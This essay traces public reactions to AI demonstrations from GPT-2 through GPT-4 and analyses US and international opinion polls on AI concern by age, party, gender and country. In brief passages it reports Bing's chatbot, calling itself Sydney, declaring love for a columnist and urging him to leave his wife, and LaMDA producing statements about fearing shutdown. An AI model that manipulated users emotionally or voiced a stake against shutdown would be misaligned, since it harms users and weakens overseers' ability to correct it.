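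Trust in OpenAI also mattered. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and blocking science, and Mark Riedl joked that withholding the model let the company talk about saving the world. Another researcher, quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen the large model when no researchers he knew of had. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. But according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, people in AI policy were largely positive. They valued the decision to withhold the model as an attempt to set rules for publishing risky research, even if this model was not especially risky.

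Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. He estimated that copying it would cost about $100,000, which would stop a small organisation but not a government that wanted to sway a foreign election. He thought withholding it would give a few months to prepare, but would also keep it from people who might build defences.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. People gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version half its size. Extremism researchers had shown that they could train the model further to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but said it could not know of every threat. By November, other organisations had already published larger models.

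People still disagree about whether OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was justified. In a Hacker News thread that surprisetalk (2026) started under the old headline, a commenter listed GPT-2 first among OpenAI's overblown claims. Defenders of the warning point to the machine-written material now on social media. The two sides are judging different predictions. Nine months passed without visible harm from GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI had also warned about what would follow as such models improved. Lipton was right that the method was routine, but OpenAI's guess that more data and computing power would keep improving it turned out to matter more.

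The ELIZA effect played some part in the amazement. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), Sarah Constantin went through the unicorn story line by line and found contradictions that a skimming reader misses, such as animals with one horn in one sentence and four in the next. But GPT-2 also had some ability that ELIZA lacked. It scored 70.7 per cent on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, compared with at least 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. The ELIZA effect is by definition an overestimate, so showing that readers saw too much in the text requires a measurement like this of what the model can do.

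The clearest case of the AI effect came from a reader of Alexander's blog. The Civil War essay gave this reader an overwhelming sense that "the median highschool essay is total garbage", rather than that the AI was good. Another reader pointed out that real essays are more coherent, but allowed that a weak student might have written this one. Both could be right about essays, but the first reader did not consider that a program had just learned, without any instruction in writing essays, to do something that schools use to assess understanding.

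### GPT-3 and LaMDA

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in June 2020 through its first commercial product. The model had more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-2. Slashdot's *Trillions of Words Analyzed, OpenAI Sets Loose AI Language Colossus* quotes a Bloomberg report that GPT-3's feats seemed at times to "border on wizardry". That July, people with early access posted many examples on Twitter, such as working web-page layouts generated from a plain description. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the hype was too much and that the model still made silly mistakes.

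The sceptics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published a set of GPT-3's mistakes in August. In one, GPT-3 was given a story about somebody who drinks cranberry juice mixed with grape juice, and it continued the story with the drinker's death. In September, the Guardian ran an opinion article by GPT-3 that assured readers it meant them no harm, and the editors disclosed that they had assembled it from eight attempts. Both the sceptics and the editors chose which outputs to show. A model's best and worst outputs can be equally genuine, but readers who see only the best will form very different beliefs about what it can do from readers who see only the worst.

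The alarm over GPT-3 was mostly about misuse and jobs, whereas the case of LaMDA, a conversational model at Google, was about the welfare of the machine. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been testing LaMDA for hateful output. In June 2022, he told the Washington Post that he thought it was sentient, meaning that it could feel. He published a transcript, edited together from several sessions, in which the model produced sentences about its feelings and its fear of being switched off. Google said its reviewers had examined the claim and found that the evidence did not support it. The company put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

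Lemoine's case is the clearest modern example of the ELIZA effect as a sincere belief, and it went beyond anything Weizenbaum described. As in 1966, much depended on the user. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had treated it like a robot and so received a robot's answers. That explanation undermines his evidence, because a system that adapts to what a questioner expects will also tell a believer that it has feelings.

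Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who had helped review and reject Lemoine's claim, was still impressed by LaMDA's abilities. He wrote in the Economist that same month that talking to it had made him feel the ground shift under his feet. The dispute ended when Google dismissed Lemoine, and nobody has since produced a test that could settle whether such a system feels anything.

### ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4

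OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and Altman reported a million users within five days. Much of the technology was already on sale to programmers, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January that it was not particularly innovative. Researchers had reacted similarly to GPT-2, but now millions of people could try the system themselves. *The Limits of Computation* traces the choice of a chat window back to ELIZA, and suggests that it appealed to the developers because it let them create personas.

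Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of its release because they looked right but were often wrong. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, partly over cheating, and lifted the ban in May, when the chancellor called the initial reaction knee-jerk. The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors dismissed it in the New York Times as a pattern-matching engine quite unlike a human mind.

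The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI on ways to detect AI-written text, was baffled by the anger at GPT. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023) he asked "how can anyone stop being fascinated for long enough to be angry?" In the same essay, he was concerned enough about cheating, propaganda and spam to want a reliable way to identify AI output.

One person can also move quickly from excitement to alarm. In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote that Microsoft's new Bing, which included a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. A week later, he published an account of a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He wrote that he knew it was not sentient, but that the exchange had still disturbed his sleep. His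 main fear had shifted from such systems' factual errors to their power to influence people.

Like Weizenbaum's secretary, Roose knew that nobody had meant the words but responded as if somebody had. Critics noted that he had steered the conversation by asking about a hidden "shadow self", and he acknowledged pushing it. But his worry did not depend on the chatbot having a mind, since persuasive words can do harm without one. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges, which made such episodes much rarer, though some users complained that the change had spoiled a personality they liked.

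OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported that it scored in around the top 10 per cent on a simulated US bar exam. Microsoft researchers with early access described it as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk.

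Opponents of the letter had incompatible reasons. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on an earlier critique of language models said the letter fed the hype by dwelling on imagined future minds when companies were already exploiting workers and spreading biased systems. Bender and Gebru were alarmed by what companies were doing but dismissed claims that GPT-4 was intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose fire-alarm essay had predicted that no demonstration would bring people to agree, declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too weak. Others, including LeCun, opposed slowing research at all.

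No major lab announced a pause, and the companies went on to train stronger models. But the letter helped bring the subject into politics, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety that November. Nobody could tell from the following six months whether the signatories' larger fear was justified, because it concerned systems that did not yet exist.

The AI effect also appeared in reactions to GPT-4's bar exam result. Many people who had taken the exam as a sign of legal ability now argued that it rewards memory, or that practice questions might have been in GPT-4's training data. Both objections are fair, and the second can be checked. Such objections become a problem when people raise them only after a machine has passed, and when they will not name a harder task in advance.

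### What famous cases leave out

These seven demonstrations are famous partly because people argued about them, so split reactions are to be expected. Suppose 100 demonstrations took place, of which 93 drew little interest and seven caused arguments. A history of only those seven would give the impression that impressive AI always divides people, when most of the time it did not interest them.

Lipton's account of the year before GPT-2 includes advances that impressed researchers but did not become worldwide stories. Two language models, ELMo and BERT, had transformed his field, and he joked that researchers heard the models' names more often than their own. A Google team had also used the same kind of model to compose piano pieces whose coherence surprised him. GPT-2, by contrast, came with vivid samples, a warning and a press campaign, and nobody can tell from this one case how much of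 the reaction each caused. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, attributes much of ELIZA's fame to timing and to its spread beyond the laboratory, and argues that Weizenbaum had meant to build a platform for studying conversation, not a chatbot.

The people whose reactions were recorded are also unusual. Most were American researchers, executives or journalists who could publish their views, and several had a stake in the outcome. People who tried ChatGPT once in December 2022, found it mildly useful and went back to work hardly appear, although they may outnumber everyone quoted here.

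## How opinion in US polls has moved since 2021

Polls reach some people who never write about AI, but according to the research website Our World in Data, comparable figures over many years are rare. Pew Research Center (2026) has one of the few national series that began before ChatGPT. Six times since 2021, it has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

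| Interviews | More concerned (%) | Equally (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

In 2021, the question opened with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The wording has stayed the same since December 2022, so a change in wording cannot explain the jump in 2023. The earlier change could at most have hidden a small shift between the first two surveys.

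### The jump in 2023

Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points, while the share giving the middle answer fell by 10 and the share who were more excited fell by 5. Different movements could produce these net changes. Out of every hundred people, ten may have moved from the middle to concern and four or five from excitement to concern. Or five may have moved from excitement to the middle while about fifteen others moved from the middle to concern.

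In the second version, the 14-point jump can come from a small change of feeling in many people. In December 2022, 46 per cent of Americans chose the middle answer, and many of them may have been like Ruth, the bookkeeper whose hope and worry were one point apart. A little more worry would move her from the middle answer to the worried one.

Concern about AI rose by 13 to 16 points in each of the four age groups in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The rise was as large among people over 65 as in any other group, though many of them no longer have a job to lose. This suggests that news coverage and conversation contributed more to the rise than people's own stakes did.

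The rise in concern does not line up neatly with the release of ChatGPT, its most obvious possible cause. The December 2022 survey began 12 days after the release, and concern was only one point higher than a year before. Either most people had not heard of ChatGPT yet or the news did not worry them. The next survey came almost eight months later, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause had all been in the news. Without a survey in between, nobody can tell how much each of these events contributed to the 14-point rise, or how much of it had nothing to do with AI.

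Other pollsters did ask about AI in those months, but with different questions. On 14 April 2023, about three weeks after the pause letter, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults online. Of these, 48 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm and 31 per cent expected more harm. Concern may therefore have risen without most people coming to expect a bad outcome.

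That May, Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023) reported that Americans' self-rated knowledge of AI had barely changed in two years. People seem to have become more worried without feeling better informed, as one would expect if they were reacting to warnings and to each other. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of what people know, because learning a little about AI can show them how much they don't know.

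### Why the total has barely moved since

AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, but concern was at 52 per cent in both years, with readings of 51 and 50 in between. If the other surveys had margins of error like the 1.8 points in 2026, the margin for a difference between two of them is about 2.5 points (1.8 times the square root of 2), so the data are consistent with no change.

Interviewing the same people twice is a good way to test whether they made up their minds in 2023 and have not changed them since. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. The correlation between people's first and second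 answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. The correlation for how often they said they used AI was similar, at 0.66. Opinions were fairly settled, but a good many people changed their answers in one direction or the other within four months.

Among the same people, opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points between the two interviews. People who had stopped paying attention to AI would be unlikely to have changed their minds so quickly about the data centres that run it.

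The idea that opinion set early fits the data less well over three years. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 per cent. Some of the rise among under-30s is due to turnover, since about a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey. But many people must also have changed their minds, because if the other three-quarters had stayed at 42 per cent, about 94 per cent of the newcomers would have to be concerned to bring the average up to 55.

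These opposite movements partly explain the flat total. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a clearer example. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, when it was 46 per cent, but it fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. A Republican who opposes slowing AI development became president during that period, which is a more likely cause of these shifts than anything the AI systems did.

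Expectations about jobs have also moved more than feelings about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Pew's respondents who thought AI would lead to fewer US jobs rose from 64 to 71 per cent, while the share who were more concerned than excited went from 51 to 52. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose more sharply, from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent, so part of the rise may have come from people forming a view for the first time.

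Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The Pew series does not show this fall and rise. Similarly, in the Quinnipiac polls, the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their job obsolete fell from 24 per cent in May 2023 to 21 per cent in April 2025, then rose to 30 per cent in March 2026.

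The online pollster YouGov also found expectations getting worse. The share of respondents who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 40 per cent in the next poll in the same series. By March 2026, the share was 47 per cent (YouGov, 2026), though that question may not be strictly comparable.

A three-way question about feelings can miss a rise in worry, because somebody whose hope stays at 4 while their worry rises from 6 to 10 gives the same answer both times. Lists of feelings have the same weakness. YouGov (2024) found that 54 per cent of Americans described their feelings about AI as "cautious", 49 per cent as "concerned" and 40 per cent as "skeptical". YouGov (2026) found 54, 47 and 38 per cent. Anyone who ticked "concerned" in 2024 had no way to report being much more concerned in 2026.

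Growing use of AI may also have offset new worries, since people who use it more tend to think better of it. In the Annenberg summer survey, 54 per cent of non-users expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 40 per cent of light users and 29 per cent of heavy users. But the effect looks small, because the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell only from 33 to 27 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026 in the Quinnipiac polls.

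If using AI caused the whole difference in opinion, turning 6 per cent of the public from non-users into light users would lower the national negative share by 6 per cent of 14 points, or less than one point. Turning them all into heavy users would lower it by 1.5 points. Existing users who came to use AI more would lower it somewhat further. But people who already like AI are probably more likely to use it, so use itself must account for less than the whole difference.

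People may also have noticed less of the improvement than specialists did. Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does certain tasks better or worse than people. The share who answered "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the shift was to "about the same", and more people still answered "worse" than "better" on every task. In late spring 2026, 38 per cent of adults under 45 and 47 per cent of those 45 and over told YouGov (2026) that AI is worse than humans at reasoning.

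In March 2026, 51 per cent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8 per cent said it was slower, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many people seem to have noticed that progress is fast without raising their opinion of what AI can do at particular tasks. If so, beliefs about AI's capabilities changed much less over three years of demonstrations than the capabilities themselves did, and people had less reason to feel differently about AI.

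### How much the wording matters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US polls from 2026, all with probability samples. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every poll, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. The table shows four of the polls. Its last column is a rough calculation that splits the middle answers evenly between the two sides and leaves out people with no opinion.

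| Poll | Question | Negative (%) | Middle (%) | Positive (%) | Negative after splitting the middle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 | 72 |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39 | 52 | 9 | 65 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39 | 35 | 18 | 61 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55 | not offered | 34 | 62 |

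Only 9 per cent gave the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup polls, which offered a middle option, compared with 34 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll, which did not. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as the share of Americans who are positive about AI. Splitting the middle responses evenly between positive and negative brings three of the polls within four points of each other. This is only a rough guide, since people in the middle don't always divide evenly when they have to choose.

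Even then, Pew's result remains the most negative, probably because concern is easier to admit to than an expectation of harm. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 80 per cent of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI and, in answer to a separate question, 35 per cent said they were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15 per cent were both. In the same poll, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so at least 25 per cent were concerned without expecting that. This group could include a parent who finds a chatbot useful at work but worries about its effect on homework.

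The fifth poll, which Ipsos ran in October for ABC News and the Washington Post, let people say how strongly they felt. The strongest feelings were mostly negative, with 17 per cent saying AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent saying "extremely good".

Answers also depend on which part of life the question is about. Across the two Annenberg surveys, 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16 per cent a negative one. For personal privacy, the figures were 6 and 69 per cent. To answer a general question, people have to combine these judgements, and their answer may depend on which one comes to mind first. Somebody who has just read about a new drug may answer differently from somebody whose data has just been stolen, even if they otherwise agree.

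### Pace and human survival

In a survey of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64 per cent said AI was moving too fast and 8 per cent said it was moving too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

In other polls on the pace of AI, *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 per cent said "too fast" in 2023. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent, and in July YouGov found 63 per cent. Among those who chose an answer, the share was 71 per cent in both months. The May answers add up to 100 per cent and the July answers to only 89, so more people in July must have been undecided.

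The same correction raises the 2023 figure to 60 per cent and the September 2026 figure to 65. A Fox News poll of January 2026, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also comes out at 60. Any rise since 2023 is modest, and differences between pollsters could account for it.

Poll results on what companies should do about it depend even more on the choices offered. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23 per cent wanted them to build it quickly even if that led to mistakes. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Together these also make up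 77 per cent, but the longer list separates people who want a halt from the larger group who want to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat). Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But the answers are weak evidence of how likely people think it is, because someone could reasonably be somewhat concerned whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in three.

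The survival question may also reflect general unease about AI. In September, 38 per cent were very concerned about human survival, the same share that had been very concerned about AI in general in March. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Only 24 per cent had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans who fear AI therefore seem to be largely afraid of the people who control it.

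### Reading causes from dates

September 2026 was close to a natural test of whether warnings change opinion, because heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 per cent in the September Quinnipiac poll, compared with 55 per cent in March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, reported the opposite trend in its title. Both can be right, because someone who has begun to fear rogue agents may still find that a chatbot improves their own daily life.

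The warnings were also competing with other news, as President Trump was publicly resisting a slowdown and data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaigns. Opposition to data centres rose sharply between the two Annenberg surveys, which shows that a change in opinion about AI may have little to do with demonstrations. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 72 per cent of people who opposed a data centre in their community cited electricity costs and 64 per cent cited water use.

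The Ipsos interviews ended on 13 October 2026, and no national poll with interviews after 20 November seems to have come out by early December. Nobody has yet measured how the wider public reacted to the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in November. If Pew asks its question again in June, as it did in the last two years, the answers will also reflect seven months of other news.

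## Which groups and countries are more alarmed or more excited

The share of Americans who worry about AI has barely changed since 2023, but the mix of people who worry has. Young adults used to be the least worried age group and are now among the most worried. Republicans used to worry more than Democrats, but by autumn 2026 they worried less. Some of these splits fit the idea that people react according to what they stand to lose, while others look more political. According to a popular theory, much of the disagreement comes from people having used different versions of AI.

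### Age

Adults under 30 have changed their minds more than any other age group in Pew's series, which McClain and Park break down by age.

| Age | More concerned, 2021 (%) | More concerned, 2023 (%) | More concerned, 2026 (%) | More excited, 2021 (%) | More excited, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 | 25 | 11 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 | 21 | 12 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 | 13 | 8 |
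| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 11 | 4 |

Worry among under-30s rose by 24 points between 2021 and 2026, while excitement fell by 14 and the middle group shrank by about 10. Worry was 12 points higher among the oldest adults than among the youngest in 2021 and 19 points higher in 2023, but only 4 points higher in 2026. A figure for one age group in one year can be off by several points, because each group is only part of the sample. But worry among under-30s rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 47 and then 55, and a rise that steady is unlikely to be due to chance.

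Younger adults use AI the most, but adults under 30 are also the most likely to expect harm from it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which 57 per cent of those under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of those 50 and over. Forty-eight per cent of under-30s expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of people aged 30 to 49 and 37 per cent of those 50 and over. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that under-30s were also the most likely to expect AI to harm them personally. In a poll by Gallup and Bentley University, reported by Semafor, nearly half of 18- to 29-year-olds said that AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults.

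Young people have mixed views of AI, though. YouGov (2026) found in February that they were more likely than older people to trust it. In May, YouGov found that they were also more likely to expect economic gains that benefit everyone, and to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on. One person could hold all of these views, such as a student who uses a chatbot for every essay but expects one to take the job she is studying for.

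Fear for jobs is the obvious explanation for the rise in worry, but young people are now only about as likely as older people to expect job losses. Gallup (2026) found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in a year, while the share who expect more jobs fell from 14 to 5 per cent. In Pew's June 2026 data, 73 per cent of under-30s expected fewer jobs, as did 74 per cent of people aged 30 to 49 and 72 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. Yet people aged 50 to 64 were 8 points less worried about AI in general than under-30s. They may have less at stake, since a 60-year-old can expect to retire before the jobs disappear, while a 22-year-old is looking for a first job and has forty years of work ahead.

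Adults under 30 also have concerns beyond work. McClain and Park note that they largely expect AI to make creativity and human connection harder to find. Most of them use chatbots, but they are as likely to say these tools hurt their own creativity as help it.

### Party

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The gap had closed by June 2025, when 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, as reported in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. These figures count independents with the party they lean towards. Democratic concern rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023, and Republican concern fell by 9 points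 after 2023, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

In 2026 Democrats became the more worried party, at least on questions about speed and danger. In May, 77 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast. In late September, Labow found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought so. The figures come from different pollsters but are roughly comparable, because nearly everyone in both polls chose an answer. If the comparison holds, the gap widened because fewer Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, at a time when a Republican president was publicly resisting a slowdown. In another September poll, YouGov found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were "very serious".

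Trust in the government and companies that oversee or build AI has also shifted along party lines. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the US government's ability to regulate AI. The two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but in a poll described by The Washington Times (2026), 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their views had become more positive in the past year. Little about the technology would make it safer for one party's voters than for the other's, so people seem to be taking cues from their own party.

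The parties agree on more than this suggests. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about environmental harm and competing with other countries. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent of adults said they could trust neither, more than chose either party. In an earlier poll, from 2025, 37 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans expected AI to do more to hurt than help the environment, according to *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago.

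Political parties took a long time to divide over AI, even though it threatens to rearrange the labour market and such changes have often caused bitter political conflict. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) investigates the delay through a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. There was public demand for politicians to exploit. Among people who read no political message, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce employment, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 per cent said they would sign a petition. Only 24 per cent picked the right description of how a language model works (by prediction) from three options.

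The other participants each read one of three invented political statements. One promised growth and support for AI, one warned of lost jobs and promised to protect workers, and one combined the two. The pessimistic statement increased the share of people wanting political action by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one reduced it by 2.6. But people who already viewed the technology favourably reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and those who viewed it unfavourably reacted more to the optimistic one, so the messages brought the two sides closer together. The optimistic and balanced statements also reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Only about 3 per cent of participants signed a real petition on Change.org, and just over half of those chose the balanced text.

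Battiston and colleagues conclude that a party has little to gain by campaigning on AI, because discussing it tends to pull voters towards the middle and make them less likely to act. That may well have been right in late 2024. However, the invented statements did not come from any real leader, so participants could respond only to the argument. When a president takes a side, his supporters also learn what people like them are supposed to think. The 22-point gap of September 2026 suggests that a president taking a side can divide people on AI even where arguments alone do not.

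### Women, men and AI experts

Women remain more wary of AI than men, even though they now use chatbots almost as much. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) shows that 39 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women used chatbots in 2024. By February 2026 the figures were 50 and 47 per cent. Yet 68 per cent of women thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 58 per cent of men.

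Women differ from men mainly in being less optimistic about AI, rather than more pessimistic. When asked how AI would affect them personally, 17 per cent of women and 29 per cent of men expected a positive impact, while 33 per cent of women and 27 per cent of men expected a negative one. Women were also more often unsure.

Men may get more out of the same tools than women do. They were more likely to use chatbots every day (27 per cent against 20) and to say that chatbots helped their productivity (35 against 25). They were also more likely to use most of the less common brands, although ChatGPT was just as popular with women. These figures could equally mean that people who like AI find more uses for it.

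AI experts differ from the public much more than women differ from men. For a report published in April 2025, Pew surveyed the general public and 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. Among these experts, 47 per cent were more excited than concerned, compared with 11 per cent of the public, and 15 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 per cent of the public. AI would reduce the number of jobs according to 39 per cent of the experts and 64 per cent of the public.

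Knowledge of AI may not be the only reason experts fear it less than the public does. Experts have chosen to spend their careers on AI, and most of them earn a living from it, so they also differ from the public in temperament and stakes. The report also found that 63 per cent of male experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36 per cent of female experts. If optimism came from knowledge, one would expect a smaller gap between men and women who publish on AI.

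### Countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries in an international survey Pew published in October 2025. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea.

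The other large comparison is the AI Monitor, run by the market research company Ipsos, which asks people separately whether products that use AI make them excited and whether they make them nervous. In the 2025 edition, which covered 30 countries, an average of 52 per cent said excited and 53 per cent said nervous, so at least some people must have said both. Countries differ widely. In the 2024 edition, 83 per cent of people in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia agreed that such products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands.

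Ipsos recruits its participants online. In countries where many people are poor or live far from cities, the sample is richer, more urban and better educated than the population, and such people are the most likely to gain from new technology. So the enthusiasm Ipsos finds in Indonesia is probably higher than in the population as a whole. Translation can also change how strong a word like "nervous" sounds, and people in some countries are more inclined to agree with any statement they read.

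Even after allowing for that, some real difference almost certainly remains, and nobody has a good single explanation for it. Familiarity may play a part. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. People who have heard little about AI have heard few warnings about it. But familiarity cannot explain why South Korea, one of the most technologically advanced countries in the world, was the least worried in Pew's survey. Trust may matter more. In India, 89 per cent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 22 per cent in Greece, where worry is about as common as in the United States.

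The three countries in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues have very different welfare systems and labour laws, but pessimism about jobs, demand for political action and the effect of each statement were similar in all three. This may not be true outside rich Western democracies.

### Worry for society and worry for oneself

Americans in almost every group are more likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on society than on themselves. In the survey that Gottfried and colleagues describe, 40 per cent of adults expected a negative impact on society and 16 per cent a positive one, while 31 per cent expected a negative impact on themselves and 23 per cent a positive one. The negative share was higher for society than for oneself by 11 points among under-30s, 9 points in both older age groups, 10 points among women and 9 points among men.

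*What's scaring people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, examined the same gap within individuals. In October 2025, the study asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. High concern was much more common for society (55 per cent) than for their own lives (35 per cent). About 43 per cent were more concerned about society than about themselves, 2.4 per cent were more concerned about themselves, and the rest gave the same answer to both. Participants came from an opt-in recruitment platform, so the percentages may not fit the whole country, but a somewhat unusual sample would not explain such a large difference.

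People can reasonably worry more about AI's effect on the country than on their own job. Suppose everyone correctly believes that AI will eliminate one job in five. Every worker can then be very worried about the country and still reasonably expect to keep their own job, because four in five will. The gap could also reflect wishful thinking, since people in many studies rate their own chance of misfortune as below average. Polls alone can't show which explanation is right, because nobody yet knows how many people AI will harm or who they will be.

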